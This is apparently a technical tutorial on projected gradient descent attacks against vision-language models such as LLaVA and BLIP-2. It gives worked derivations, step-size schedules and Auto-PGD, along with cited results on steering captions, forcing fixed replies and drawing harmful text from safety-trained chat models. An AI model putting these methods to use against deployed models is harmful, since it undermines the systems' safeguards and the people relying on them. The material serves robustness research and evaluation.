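# Projected gradient descent perturbations against vision-language models

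## Vision-language models, adversarial images and pixel bounds

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in an image and some text and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that such a model misreads it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for choosing the changes. PGD uses the network's gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel value, how much the network's output would shift if that value rose slightly, and it keeps every change within a fixed limit.

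Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, started with a picture of an armchair in the shape of an avocado, which BLIP-2, an open captioning model, described correctly. They then added a perturbation, an array of small changes to the pixel values, computed to make BLIP-2 describe a sketch of a Porsche 911 instead. BLIP-2 captioned the altered picture "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown", although to the eye it still showed an armchair.

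### From pixels to text

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. LLaVA is a convenient model for showing how such a grid is processed, because it has few parts. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by joining the image encoder from the CLIP model to Vicuna, an open chat model.

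Software first crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into small square patches. This design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, has N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 14-pixel patches has 256. The LLaVA set-up in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) has 576 patches in a 24 by 24 grid, which at the same patch size means an image 336 pixels wide. Each 14-pixel patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a single vector.

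These vectors go into the vision encoder, a stack of layers in which each patch's vector picks up information from the others. The encoder produces two kinds of output. The patch features are one vector per patch, each still tied to its place in the image. The global feature is a single vector that summarizes the whole image. It is the final state of the class token, an extra vector that the encoder adds to the sequence at the start. LLaVA's language model uses the patch features, but attacks may target either kind.

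The connector then converts the encoder's features into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. *SVIT* (2023), a follow-up that reuses LLaVA's architecture, calls it the "vision-language connector". Liu and colleagues used a single matrix for this step. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a tutorial, describes a design that uses a small multi-layer network instead. Other models have more elaborate connectors, such as the Q-former in BLIP-2 or the gated cross-attention in Flamingo. In LLaVA, the connector produces 576 "visual tokens", which the software joins to the M tokens of the user's question to make one sequence of 576 + M vectors.

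From there on the language model does what it does with any text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the image, the instruction and whatever it has already written, so that the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer | image, instruction) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Two features of this arrangement make it open to attack. First, every stage from patch to probability is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of an answer word's probability with respect to any pixel value. Second, the language model in LLaVA never receives the pixels. If the encoder's features for an armchair resemble those of a car, no later stage has access to the image to correct them.

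### CLIP and its relatives

OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the true pairs and lowered it for the billion or so mismatched combinations. The vectors for a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" should therefore point in similar directions.

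Builders of vision-language models had good reasons to use CLIP's image encoder. Its features already line up with language, which may be why Liu and colleagues could use a single matrix as the connector. The features also carried over to new tasks. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 classifier without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that classifier was trained on. OpenAI also released the weights, so builders could download the encoder instead of doing a large training run themselves. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that CLIP's embeddings have also been used to guide image captioning and text-to-image models.

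OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, and other groups trained their own versions on public collections. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists ALIGN, BASIC and OpenCLIP among the successors. It also points out that OpenAI's CLIP filtered the two billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B, a dataset used to train OpenCLIP, so the two models are more closely related than separate training runs would suggest.

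The reuse of vision encoders matters to attackers. Liu and colleagues kept the CLIP encoder's weights frozen through both stages of LLaVA's training, so anyone with the public CLIP weights has an exact copy of LLaVA's vision encoder, even without access to LLaVA itself.

### Access, goals and transfer

Researchers classify attacks first by the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker lacks these and may only be able to submit an image and read the reply, as with a commercial service.

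Attackers usually get around a black box in one of two ways. They can query it repeatedly, as Zhao and colleagues did by sending in 100 randomly varied copies of an image at each step and estimating a gradient from how the replies changed. Or they can compute the perturbation on an open model, the surrogate, and give the finished image to the model under attack, the victim. The perturbation has transferred if it also works on the victim. The same image is a white-box attack on the surrogate and a black-box attack on the victim, and a paper may report a very high success rate without much emphasis on which of the two it measured.

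Zhao and colleagues used CLIP and a related model, BLIP, as surrogates, and tested the resulting images on victim models including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The set-up has changed little since. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP as surrogates. Their victims were six open models, including Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, and in some experiments three commercial models, on which the attacks worked less often on average.

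Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack only has to make the answer wrong, while a targeted attack has to steer it to content chosen in advance, as with the Porsche. The targeted attack is much harder because there are countless wrong captions for an armchair, and few of them match the chosen content.

Deciding whether a targeted attack has worked takes judgement, because two captions can mean much the same thing but share few words. Zhao and colleagues reported a similarity score between the victim's reply and the target text but set no threshold for success. Shahgir and colleagues had the victim caption both the adversarial image and the target image, used another language model to rate the captions' agreement from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or more as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images that meet a paper's success criterion, so two papers'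 rates are comparable only if their criteria are.

Adversarial images predate vision-language models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, they found barely perceptible changes that flipped the label, often on networks with a different design or different training data as well. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced their slow search with one step along the sign of the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for many small steps, which is PGD. Other researchers meanwhile attacked captioning and question-answering systems, mostly of an older type and mostly with white-box access or untargeted goals. Attacks on large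 vision-language models followed in 2023. Zhao and colleagues published in May, and in June *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) used perturbed images to draw profane and otherwise harmful text from chat models trained to avoid it. The text-only attacks of the time could not do this reliably.

Image perturbations can also be used defensively. Shahgir and colleagues present their method partly as a way for people to protect their images from other people's models. An owner might perturb images to frustrate automated scraping or unauthorised training, or to protect faces from recognition, and a website might do it to harden its CAPTCHAs. The mathematics is the same as in an attack, but the owner has a harder task than an attacker targeting one model. The owner seldom knows which model will process the image, so the perturbation has to transfer widely, and it has to take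 little enough compute to be practical for a large collection.

### The ℓ∞ bound

Any attack of this kind needs a rule about how much it may change, since with no limit one could simply paste in a photograph of a Porsche. The usual rule is the ℓ∞ bound (say "ell-infinity"). Write δ for the perturbation. Its ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest single entry, and the rule is that this must not exceed a budget ε:

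‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At ε = 8/255, each value can move up or down by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. At 16/255, the limit is 16 levels, about 6%. The bound does not limit how many values change, and an attack will generally change most of them. At 8/255, each value has 17 possible settings (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255), and the number of different images inside the bound has roughly 185,000 digits.

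Papers write ε on different scales. Zhao and colleagues write ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, for what others write as 8/255. Older papers need more careful reading. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about 64 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. A person can still easily read nearly black-and-white digits after a change that large, but the change would be obvious on a photograph.

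Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can matter using a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For the same bound ε, the change in the sum therefore grows with the number of input values. If every weight had size 0.01, a perturbation of 8/255 on our 150,528 values would change the sum by about 47. Random noise that moved each value up or down by the same amount would typically change it by only about 0.12, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to appear. The attack works because thousands of tiny changes all push the output the same way, and the attacker uses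 the gradient to find the direction for each change.

The original argument for this bound came from the precision of image files. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. This is a good argument for a bound of one level, but bounds of 8 or 16 levels rest on the looser claim that people will probably not notice the change. The bound is also convenient, because clipping each value separately brings a perturbation back inside it with almost no computation. By 2023 the choice was largely habit, and Zhao and colleagues used 8/255 because it was the most common setting in the literature.

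The bound limits how much each pixel value can change, but not how visible the change is. In grass or gravel, a change of 16 levels may vanish into the texture. On clear sky or a plain wall, it can show as grain or blotches, because two neighbouring pixels that used to match can end up 32 levels apart. The bound also excludes some changes that hardly anyone would notice, such as shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which changes values along every sharp edge by far more than 16 levels. Mądry and colleagues called the ℓ∞ bound a natural choice, but also wrote that fuller measures of perceptual similarity were an important direction for research.

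Zhao and colleagues measured the loss of image quality with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing their features inside a neural network. As they raised ε from 2 to 64 levels, image quality kept falling while the attack's success at steering the answer levelled off, and they took 8 as a reasonable compromise for the model they tested. The choice of ε strongly affects success rates when a perturbation has to transfer to another model. PRAFAttack, the strongest of the existing attacks that Shahgir and colleagues compared, succeeded on 61.6% of image pairs at 16/255, averaged over six open models, and on 22.5% at 8/255.

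## The projected gradient descent update, step by step

Even at 8/255, the bound allows far too many images to test them all, so an attacker needs a way to search for one that works. The search uses a loss L, a number that rises as the model does worse on an image. For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a vision-language model, L could be the cross-entropy for the words of a correct caption. If x is the original image, the attacker wants the perturbation δ inside the bound that makes L(x + δ) as large as possible.

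### The best single step

Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. Write g for the gradient of L at x, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

L(x) is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum large while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The bound limits each value separately, which means that the attacker can deal with the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice for δᵢ is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|. Over the whole image, the best perturbation and the resulting gain in loss are

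δ = ε · sign(g)  and  ε · Σᵢ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, is the sum of the sizes of its entries.

The update keeps only the signs of the gradient because the bound limits each pixel value separately. A pixel value with a small gradient entry contributes little, but moving it less would not let any other value move further. Suppose the gradient for three pixel values is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε is 8 levels. The sign step is (8, −8, 8), which raises the loss by 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. If the attacker instead scaled the gradient until its largest entry reached 8, the step would be (8, −3.2, 1.6). The loss would then rise by only 4.8, because the second and third values would move less than half as far as the bound allows.

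The sign rule is specific to the ℓ∞ bound. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general version, in which each norm used to measure δ has a matching norm for the gradient. If the bound is on the ℓ2 norm of δ, for example, the best perturbation points along the gradient itself.

Goodfellow and colleagues called the ℓ∞ version the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

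x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one backward pass through the network, to compute the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph, with a perturbation equivalent to one level out of 255. For logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of the pixel values through a fixed rising curve, the straight-line argument is exact, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the bound. A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong after FGSM at ε = 0.25, the large bound that Goodfellow and colleagues used for digits.

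A targeted attack uses the same derivation with the sign reversed. The attacker computes the loss for the desired answer and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss and makes that answer more probable.

### Why the gain grows with the size of the image

The gain ε‖g‖₁ is a sum over every pixel value in the image. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so the gain becomes Goodfellow and colleagues' ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average magnitude of the weights. To test how much random noise differs from such a perturbation, they trained a digit classifier on images with every pixel moved randomly up or down by ε. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% for the same kind of network trained on FGSM images.

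Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected one part of this argument by pointing out that the average weight m normally shrinks as the number of pixel values n grows. Goodfellow and colleagues had held m fixed, so doubling n doubled the gain. Before training, builders set a network's weights at random, using smaller weights for units with more inputs so that signals keep a steady strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√n, and the sizes of n such weights add up to about √n. Going from an image 224 pixels wide to one 336 pixels wide multiplies n by 2.25, so the gain should rise by a factor of 1.5 rather than 2.25, which still makes the larger image easier to attack.

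They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. They enlarged the photographs to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks at each size. The networks were equally accurate on clean images at every size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in line with √n, and networks trained on larger images were easier to attack. Copied pixels add no new information, so the added vulnerability must have come from the networks. Their proof covers untrained networks made of ordinary feedforward layers, but not residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are used throughout CLIP's vision transformers.

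There is also evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the boundaries of these regions along the line from a clean image to its FGSM version. The two images were in different regions, whereas the explanation implies they should be in the same one. The line towards the FGSM image also crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

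That seems a little too strong as a judgment of FGSM itself, because a path can cross many boundaries and still climb at about the same average rate.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient predicted very well how vulnerable a network was, even to attacks of many steps. However, they allowed changes of only 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than one of the 256 intensity levels in an 8-bit image. For changes of 8 or 16 levels, the gradient at the original image is less reliable, so the natural fix is to recompute it during the attack.

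### Many small steps with two clips

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with what they called the basic iterative method. It takes a small sign step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again. PGD has the same update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip₀,₂₅₅( clipₓ,ε( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)) ) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The inner clip keeps each value within ε of its value in the original image x. The outer clip keeps it within the valid pixel range, 0 to 255. Together they keep each value between the larger of 0 and x − ε and the smaller of 255 and x + ε. The order of the two clips doesn't affect the result.

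These clips are the "projection" in the method's name. Projecting a point onto a set means replacing it with the nearest point in the set, which for a box-shaped set means clipping each value separately. "Descent" fits a targeted attack, which lowers a loss, but an untargeted attack raises it, so Mądry and colleagues describe that attack as descent on the negative loss.

This example shows how the clips affect three pixels with values (100, 200, 252), using ε = 8 and α = 3. The attack starts from the clean image. The gradient signs are (+, −, +) for the first three steps, and then the first sign flips.

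| Step | Gradient signs | Perturbation before clipping | After both clips | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, −, +) | (3, −3, 3) | (3, −3, 3) | (103, 197, 255) |
| 2 | (+, −, +) | (6, −6, 6) | (6, −6, 3) | (106, 194, 255) |
| 3 | (+, −, +) | (9, −9, 6) | (8, −8, 3) | (108, 192, 255) |
| 4 | (−, −, +) | (5, −11, 6) | (5, −8, 3) | (105, 192, 255) |

Neither clip changes any value at step 1. At step 2 the third value would become 258, so the valid-pixel clip returns it to 255, as it does at every later step. The ε clip first acts at step 3, when it cuts the changes to the first two values from 9 levels to 8. At step 4 it holds the change to the second value at −8, while the change to the first value moves back inside the bound.

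FGSM with the valid-pixel clip would have gone straight to (8, −8, 3), where PGD stood after step 3. As long as the gradient signs stay the same, PGD's small steps only reach the same corner more slowly. PGD does better when a sign changes on the way, as the first value's did here, because raising that value further would then lower the loss.

This happens often enough on real images to matter. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that labelled 92.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a bound of 8 levels, FGSM cut its accuracy to 27.5%, and seven steps of PGD cut it to 1.2%. When they trained the same design on FGSM images, it labelled 90.9% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of PGD images. It had learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, so a test with FGSM alone would have made it look very robust.

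Kurakin and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same difference on ImageNet photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier even at the smallest bounds, but raising the bound as far as 32 levels had little further effect. The iterative method caused more misclassifications than FGSM at bounds below 48 levels, and its finer perturbations left the picture recognisable.

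### The random start

Kurakin and colleagues began at the clean image, while Mądry and colleagues began at a random point inside the bound, drawing each entry of the first perturbation uniformly between −ε and ε. The random start hinders the attacker very little, since random changes mostly cancel out and every later step stays inside the same bound. It also makes repeated attempts worthwhile, because PGD would otherwise follow the same path every time. The attacker can run PGD from several random starts and keep the image with the highest loss.

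Some losses require a random start. For example, an attacker may try to maximize the squared distance between an encoder's features for the perturbed image and those for the clean image. At the clean image, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and a sign step leaves the image unchanged. Adding a small random perturbation first gives the method a nonzero gradient to follow.

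### What 100,000 restarts found

Mądry and colleagues treated attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ],  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the perturbation of a given image that maximizes the loss with the weights fixed. The outer problem, the defence, is to find weights that keep this maximum loss low. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Someone attacking a finished model needs to solve only the inner problem.

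There was good reason to expect the inner maximization to be intractable, because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima and a method that always steps uphill will stop at whichever one it reaches. If the loss differed greatly between these maxima, the outcome of PGD would depend on luck, and a failed attack would be little evidence that the model is robust.

Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10. They ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For any one image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and networks they had trained on PGD images, although the losses were much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

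The runs had found different peaks. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points inside the bound, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a linear approximation of the loss cannot explain. An image evidently has a great many perturbations that work about equally well, and a single run of PGD will usually find one.

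From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a universal first-order adversary, meaning that no other attack that relies on gradients of the loss will find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

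Their own test of the conjecture was fairly weak. A CIFAR-10 network they had trained on PGD images kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD and 46.8% under an attack using a different loss, devised by Carlini and Wagner. But they also used PGD to optimise that loss, so the second attack was not very independent of the first.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later provided a harder test with AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of their MNIST model from 89.62% to 88.50%. These losses are small after several years of work on better attacks, which supports the conjecture. On MNIST, though,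 the most effective of the four was Square Attack, which the conjecture does not cover because it uses random search instead of gradients.

The claim that the peaks are similar in height is also a conjecture, which Mądry and colleagues did not prove. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist where random restarts would not find them. They ran the restarts on only ten images and small classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528, and the classifiers had no text-generating stages like those of a vision-language model. It would be unwise to assume without checking that the peaks are also similar in height for vision-language models.

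### When the gradient vanishes

PGD can also fail for a much more mundane reason, which is that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities p. The gradient of the cross-entropy for the correct label y is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇zᵢ

If the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term is close to 0. In exact arithmetic, this would not affect the PGD update, because even a tiny nonzero number has a sign. But a computer stores numbers with limited precision and can round a tiny gradient entry to exactly zero. The sign of that entry is then zero too, and PGD leaves that pixel value unchanged.

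Multiplying all the logits by the same constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. If two labels' logits differ by 5, the less likely label has a probability of about 0.007, and the gradient is usable. If the logits are multiplied by 100, that probability falls to around 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for the usual 32-bit format, so the computer stores zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, even though the network is as easy to fool as before.

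Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with a bound of about 8 levels, first on the original network and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original network, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits restored the gradient, and measured robustness dropped sharply, even though the division doesn't change the classifier's decisions.

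Their full evaluation shows how misleading the first result was. The classifier labelled 81.30% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a version of PGD that sets its own step size but still uses the cross-entropy loss, and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they had not missed the weakness. For another network in the same comparison, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the same method with a different loss.

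That other loss is Croce and Hein's remedy. It is called the difference of logits ratio, and in its basic, untargeted form it is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The top of the fraction measures the correct label's lead over its nearest rival. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and bottom alike, so the loss stays the same. It does not rescue PGD from every difficulty. One of the defences that Croce and Hein tested made the classifier's output jump abruptly between nearby images, which left the gradient of little use under either loss, and Square Attack did much better.

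A perturbation that fools a model proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed PGD attack may only mean that the gradient was unusable. This is most likely in an untargeted attack on a confident model, where the probability p of the correct answer starts near 1 and the factor (p − 1) in the gradient is close to 0. In a targeted attack, p is the probability of the chosen answer, which usually starts near 0. The factor is then close to −1, so the first steps have a steep slope to follow.

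## Step size, number of iterations and starting point

Even with a usable gradient, the strength of a PGD attack depends on how far each pixel value moves in one step (α), how many steps the attack takes (T), and where it starts. Poor choices can make a fragile model look robust, and papers differ widely on all three.

### Steps that are too small or too large

If the steps are too small for the number of iterations, the attack searches only a tiny part of the region that the bound allows. For example, with a bound of 8 levels, ten steps of 0.1 level can move a pixel value by at most 1 level.

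Steps that are too large make the attack jump back and forth over the best point. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps near that point because the gradient shrinks there. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its steps stay the same size. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel value has changed by +3 levels, and the attack starts from the clean image. Steps of 2 levels take the change to +2, then +4, then back to +2, and it keeps alternating between those values. Steps of 16 levels take it to +16, which the clip cuts to +8, then to −8, then back to +8.

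Any step of 2ε or more moves a pixel value to an edge of its allowed range, wherever it started, so the attack tests only perturbations at the corners of the allowed box. This would be harmless in a linear model, because the best perturbation is itself a corner. In a real network, thousands of values overshoot at once, and each overshoot changes the gradient for the others.

### How far the perturbation can travel

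The ratio αT/ε is a rough check on the settings. It is the greatest distance a pixel value could travel during the attack, in units of the bound. If the ratio is below 1, an attack that starts from the clean image cannot reach the bound. With a random start, the ratio must be at least 2 for every corner to be reachable from every starting point, because a value that begins at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach +ε.

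Early papers stayed close to these minimums. Kurakin and colleagues started from the clean image and moved each value by 1 level per step for 20 steps, with a bound of 16 levels, so the total distance was 25% above the minimum. Mądry and colleagues used random starts, and when they tested their networks at a range of bounds, they took 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. This total was also 25% above the minimum for a random start. They chose this step size so that the perturbation could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. Their choice appears to be the source of the common rule α = 2.5ε/T.

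Recent attacks on vision-language models often take many more steps. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 steps of 1 level to push an image's features in the vision encoder away from their clean values. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 300 steps, with a shrinking step size, to make a model give one fixed reply whatever the question. The table gives ε and α in levels out of 255.

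| Attack | ε | α | T | αT/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, training on CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, tests at several bounds | varied | ε/40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, most models | 16 | 1, shrinking to 0.001 | 300 | about 2.7 |
| Mei and colleagues, transfer to other encoders | 16 | 3.2 | 100 | 20 |
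| Mei and colleagues, main tests | 4 | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| Mei and colleagues, main tests | 2 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Croce and Hein, fixed-step comparison | varied | ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε | 100 | 10, 25 or 200 |

An attack can have a high ratio and still be weak. A single step of 2.5ε has the same ratio as Mądry and colleagues' 100 steps, but after clipping it is the same as FGSM. The ratio also includes distance that clipping removes and moves that later steps reverse. The ratio is mainly useful for spotting attacks that could not have reached most of the allowed region, which is worth checking whenever a paper reports that a model withstood PGD.

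### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack, requires the user to choose only the number of steps. It sets everything else, including the step size, based on that number and its own progress.

It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box at once. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and the later ones follow at shorter and shorter intervals. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

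- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The first condition detects overshooting, and the second detects cycles. For example, if the loss keeps rising for three steps and falling all the way back on the fourth, the run makes no progress but never triggers the first condition.

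Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also returns to the best image it has found. Smaller steps search only near their starting point, so it makes sense to start them from a good image. Halving at all eight checkpoints reduces the step size from 2ε to ε/128, or from 16 levels to about 0.06 for a bound of 8 levels.

The schedule scales with the number of steps. A 1,000-step run explores for 220 steps before its first checkpoint, so its loss rises more slowly at first than in a short run but ends higher.

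Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the current one. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, 35 with the difference of logits ratio loss, and 37 with the Carlini and Wagner loss.

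Auto-PGD's average gain was small, though. The fixed-step version that most often did best used momentum and a step size of ε/4. With cross-entropy, it reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. Switching the fixed-step version's loss to the difference of logits ratio lowered the average to 50.47%, so an evaluator with time to fix only one thing would have done better to change the loss.

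Averages understate the case for Auto-PGD, because the best fixed step size varied between classifiers and an evaluator would not know it in advance. Most of the classifiers on which a fixed step size beat Auto-PGD were ones where the largest step, 2ε, worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences had distorted the loss so much that the gradient was a poor guide, and that jumping between corners of the allowed perturbation region served as an "informed random search". On most of the other classifiers, a step of 2ε did much worse than smaller steps.

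### What a step count leaves out

Croce and Hein argue that it is misleading to present an attack with more iterations as a stronger test, as papers often do. They ran fixed-step PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, and at most of these the loss levelled off after a few iterations. With very small steps, the loss kept rising for longer, but the final result was no better.

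An attack that takes far more steps is not always much stronger. For one CIFAR-10 classifier in their comparison, the developers had reported 52.81% accuracy under a variant of PGD that took 200 iterations from each of 180 starting points, or 36,000 steps per image. Auto-PGD lowered the accuracy to 52.85% with 900 steps, 100 for each of nine wrong target labels.

The choice of loss can also matter more than the number of steps in attacks on vision-language models. Mei and colleagues ran their attack for 100 steps and two earlier ones, MIX.Attack and VT-Attack, for 1,000 steps each. They scored the captions of three models with CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with captions written by people. At a bound of 4 levels, MIX.Attack reduced the average score from 104.8 to 47.0, VT-Attack reduced it to 18.0, and the new attack reduced it to 5.8. The attacks differed mainly in their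 loss.

Some attacks also need far more computation per step than others, which a comparison at equal step counts doesn't account for. Shahgir and colleagues ran PRAFAttack and another transfer attack, MAttack-V2, for 300 steps each against the same three surrogates. PRAFAttack succeeded on 61.6% of image pairs and used 57 trillion arithmetic operations per image. MAttack-V2 succeeded on 50.5% and used 1,366 trillion, about 24 times as many, because each of its steps processes ten crops of the image and several target images.

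### How many steps a vision-language model needs

For an untargeted attack on a known vision encoder, a few steps cause most of the drop in performance. Mei and colleagues found that cutting their attack from 100 steps to ten still lowered performance by 84.4%, and that 50 steps were about as good as 100. This is less surprising given that, at a bound of 4 levels, ten steps of 1 level already give an αT/ε ratio of 2.5, the value in Mądry and colleagues' rule. Untargeted attacks are also easier than targeted ones.

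They then combined fewer steps with a looser bound. On the COCO captioning dataset, 50 steps with a bound of 8 levels reduced LLaVA-1.5's score to 5.5, compared with 7.1 for 100 steps with a bound of 4 levels, and the running time fell from 8.5 hours to 5.3. The attack was faster and stronger, but each pixel value could change by twice as much, so the result is not evidence that 50 steps work better than 100.

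A targeted attack that must produce an exact sentence is more delicate. Wang and colleagues counted success only when the reply matched the target character for character. They found that with a fixed step size, the loss fell steadily at first but fluctuated strongly in later iterations, and the attack kept switching between success and failure. This is the straddling problem again, so whether the final image works can depend on which step comes last.

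Their remedy is to shrink the step size at every iteration:

αᵢ = α₀ · γⁱ,  with 0 < γ < 1

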